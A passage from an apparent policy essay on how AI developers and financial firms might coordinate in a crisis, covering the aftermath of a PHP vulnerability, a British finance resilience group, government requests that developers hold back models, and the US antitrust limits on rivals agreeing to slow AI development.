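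The fix was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP had to correct it in November along with other critical flaws, and PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists the new security releases on 19 November. The last-minute rush may not have caused this, since the developers had finished the main change two days before the leak.

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Few break-ins had been confirmed, although *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported one by hackers linked to China. Such early reports need caution, because another security firm had just withdrawn its claim that an attack on a European government agency involved the flaws. The low number of confirmed break-ins doesn't settle Irei's question, because the shutdowns and quick updates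 may have prevented others.

### A standing group for joint response

The people who handled the PHP flaws came together for that one problem. British finance has a permanent body for joint work, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Through it, banks, other financial firms and trade associations work with the Bank of England and other authorities to prepare for disruptions such as cyber-attacks. The group produces voluntary guidance and response plans, and the sector rehearses for major incidents in market-wide exercises.

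In an emergency, the group's members would already know whom to call and have a plan to start from. But the group covers only finance, so it could not have stopped a software distributor from publishing early. A conference call among dozens of firms would also be too slow to stop an agent that can empty a loan in 20 minutes. The group could help more through preparation than through meetings. For example, members could agree on how much an agent may withdraw before its escalation hook stops it, and then test whether the people on call answer.

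### Requests and orders to AI developers

Restraint among AI developers is a slower problem. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so.

An executive order that month also called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. In an October analysis, the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims any licence requirement.

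As with persuasion in finance, officials made a request to OpenAI, and its executives had time to consider it and change their plans. But a company may find it hard to refuse a government that can issue an order instead. The German banks faced similar pressure over Korea in 1997.

Developers have also called for restraint. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only with adequate safeguards.

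A developer that delays alone does little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because its rivals keep working. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone such capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay would matter more if rivals joined it.

### When may rivals agree to slow down?

An agreement among AI developers to slow down could break competition law. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

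American law mainly asks whether competitors have made an agreement and what they have agreed to do.

| What developers do | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| One delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several delay after reading one another's public statements | Lawful if each decides alone, but a court may infer an agreement from other evidence |
| They agree to run the same safety tests | A court would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition |
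| They agree not to release models before a certain date | Very risky, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |

The subscribers therefore have to show more than similar statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. But a company can still face legal action over a proposal it makes in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a conference call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war with its only rival.

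Good intentions may not protect developers under antitrust law if they agree to slow down because racing is dangerous. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the law does not let firms argue that competition itself is harmful, and the developers would be making a similar argument. A common safety test would be easier to defend, since developers could keep competing after passing it.

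This strictness has a good reason, which is that firms can also agree to hold back at the public's expense. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. An AI slowdown could similarly protect leading developers from having to improve their products.

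### Would an official's request protect them?

Informal approval from officials would generally not protect companies that coordinate from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, large American oil companies jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that such approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to obtain immunity and the companies had not used it.

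An official who wants several developers to wait does better to ask each one separately, as Corrigan did with the New York banks in 1987, and let each decide alone. A meeting at which rivals agree on a date is legally much riskier for them. A legal order is safest for the firms, because each is then obeying the law rather than an agreement. Developers may also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, because American courts treat such requests as protected petitioning.

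Congress has sometimes protected cooperation by law. Under the Defense Production Act, the Federal Emergency Management Agency arranged a voluntary agreement in August 2020 that let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment and gave them a defence against antitrust claims. The agreement came months after the pandemic reached the United States, so this route is better suited to a long slowdown than to a sudden crisis.

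Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Guidance can also come quickly. In March 2020 the same agencies promised to answer companies' questions about joint public-health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

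But guidance describes only what the agencies intend to do. It does not bind a court or stop customers from suing, and customers who win an American antitrust case can recover three times their losses. In 2015, Congress went further than the 2014 statement by passing an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. A developer worried about lawsuits like the one in September would have reason to want a similar exemption, but one limited to safety talks might not cover an agreement to delay a model.

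Lenders have more legal room than AI developers to hold back together. In a 2005 case between United Airlines and the financiers of its aircraft, an American appeals court explained that lenders compete when they make loans but may cooperate afterwards to collect what a borrower owes. A standstill over one troubled firm leaves them free to compete for every other customer, whereas a slowdown in AI would restrict what developers compete to produce.

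People still make these decisions, so most of the difficulties with AI agents do not arise. An official can telephone a few chief executives who have the authority to commit their companies, and has weeks or months to do it. The most doubtful of the seven conditions for persuasion are a shared interest in waiting, a consequence for refusing and the legal freedom to agree. The number of developers is also harder to limit than the number of lenders to one firm. Chinese companies produce open-weight models only months behind the best, and American officials have little influence over those companies. American developers could therefore lose their lead if they slowed down for much longer than that gap.
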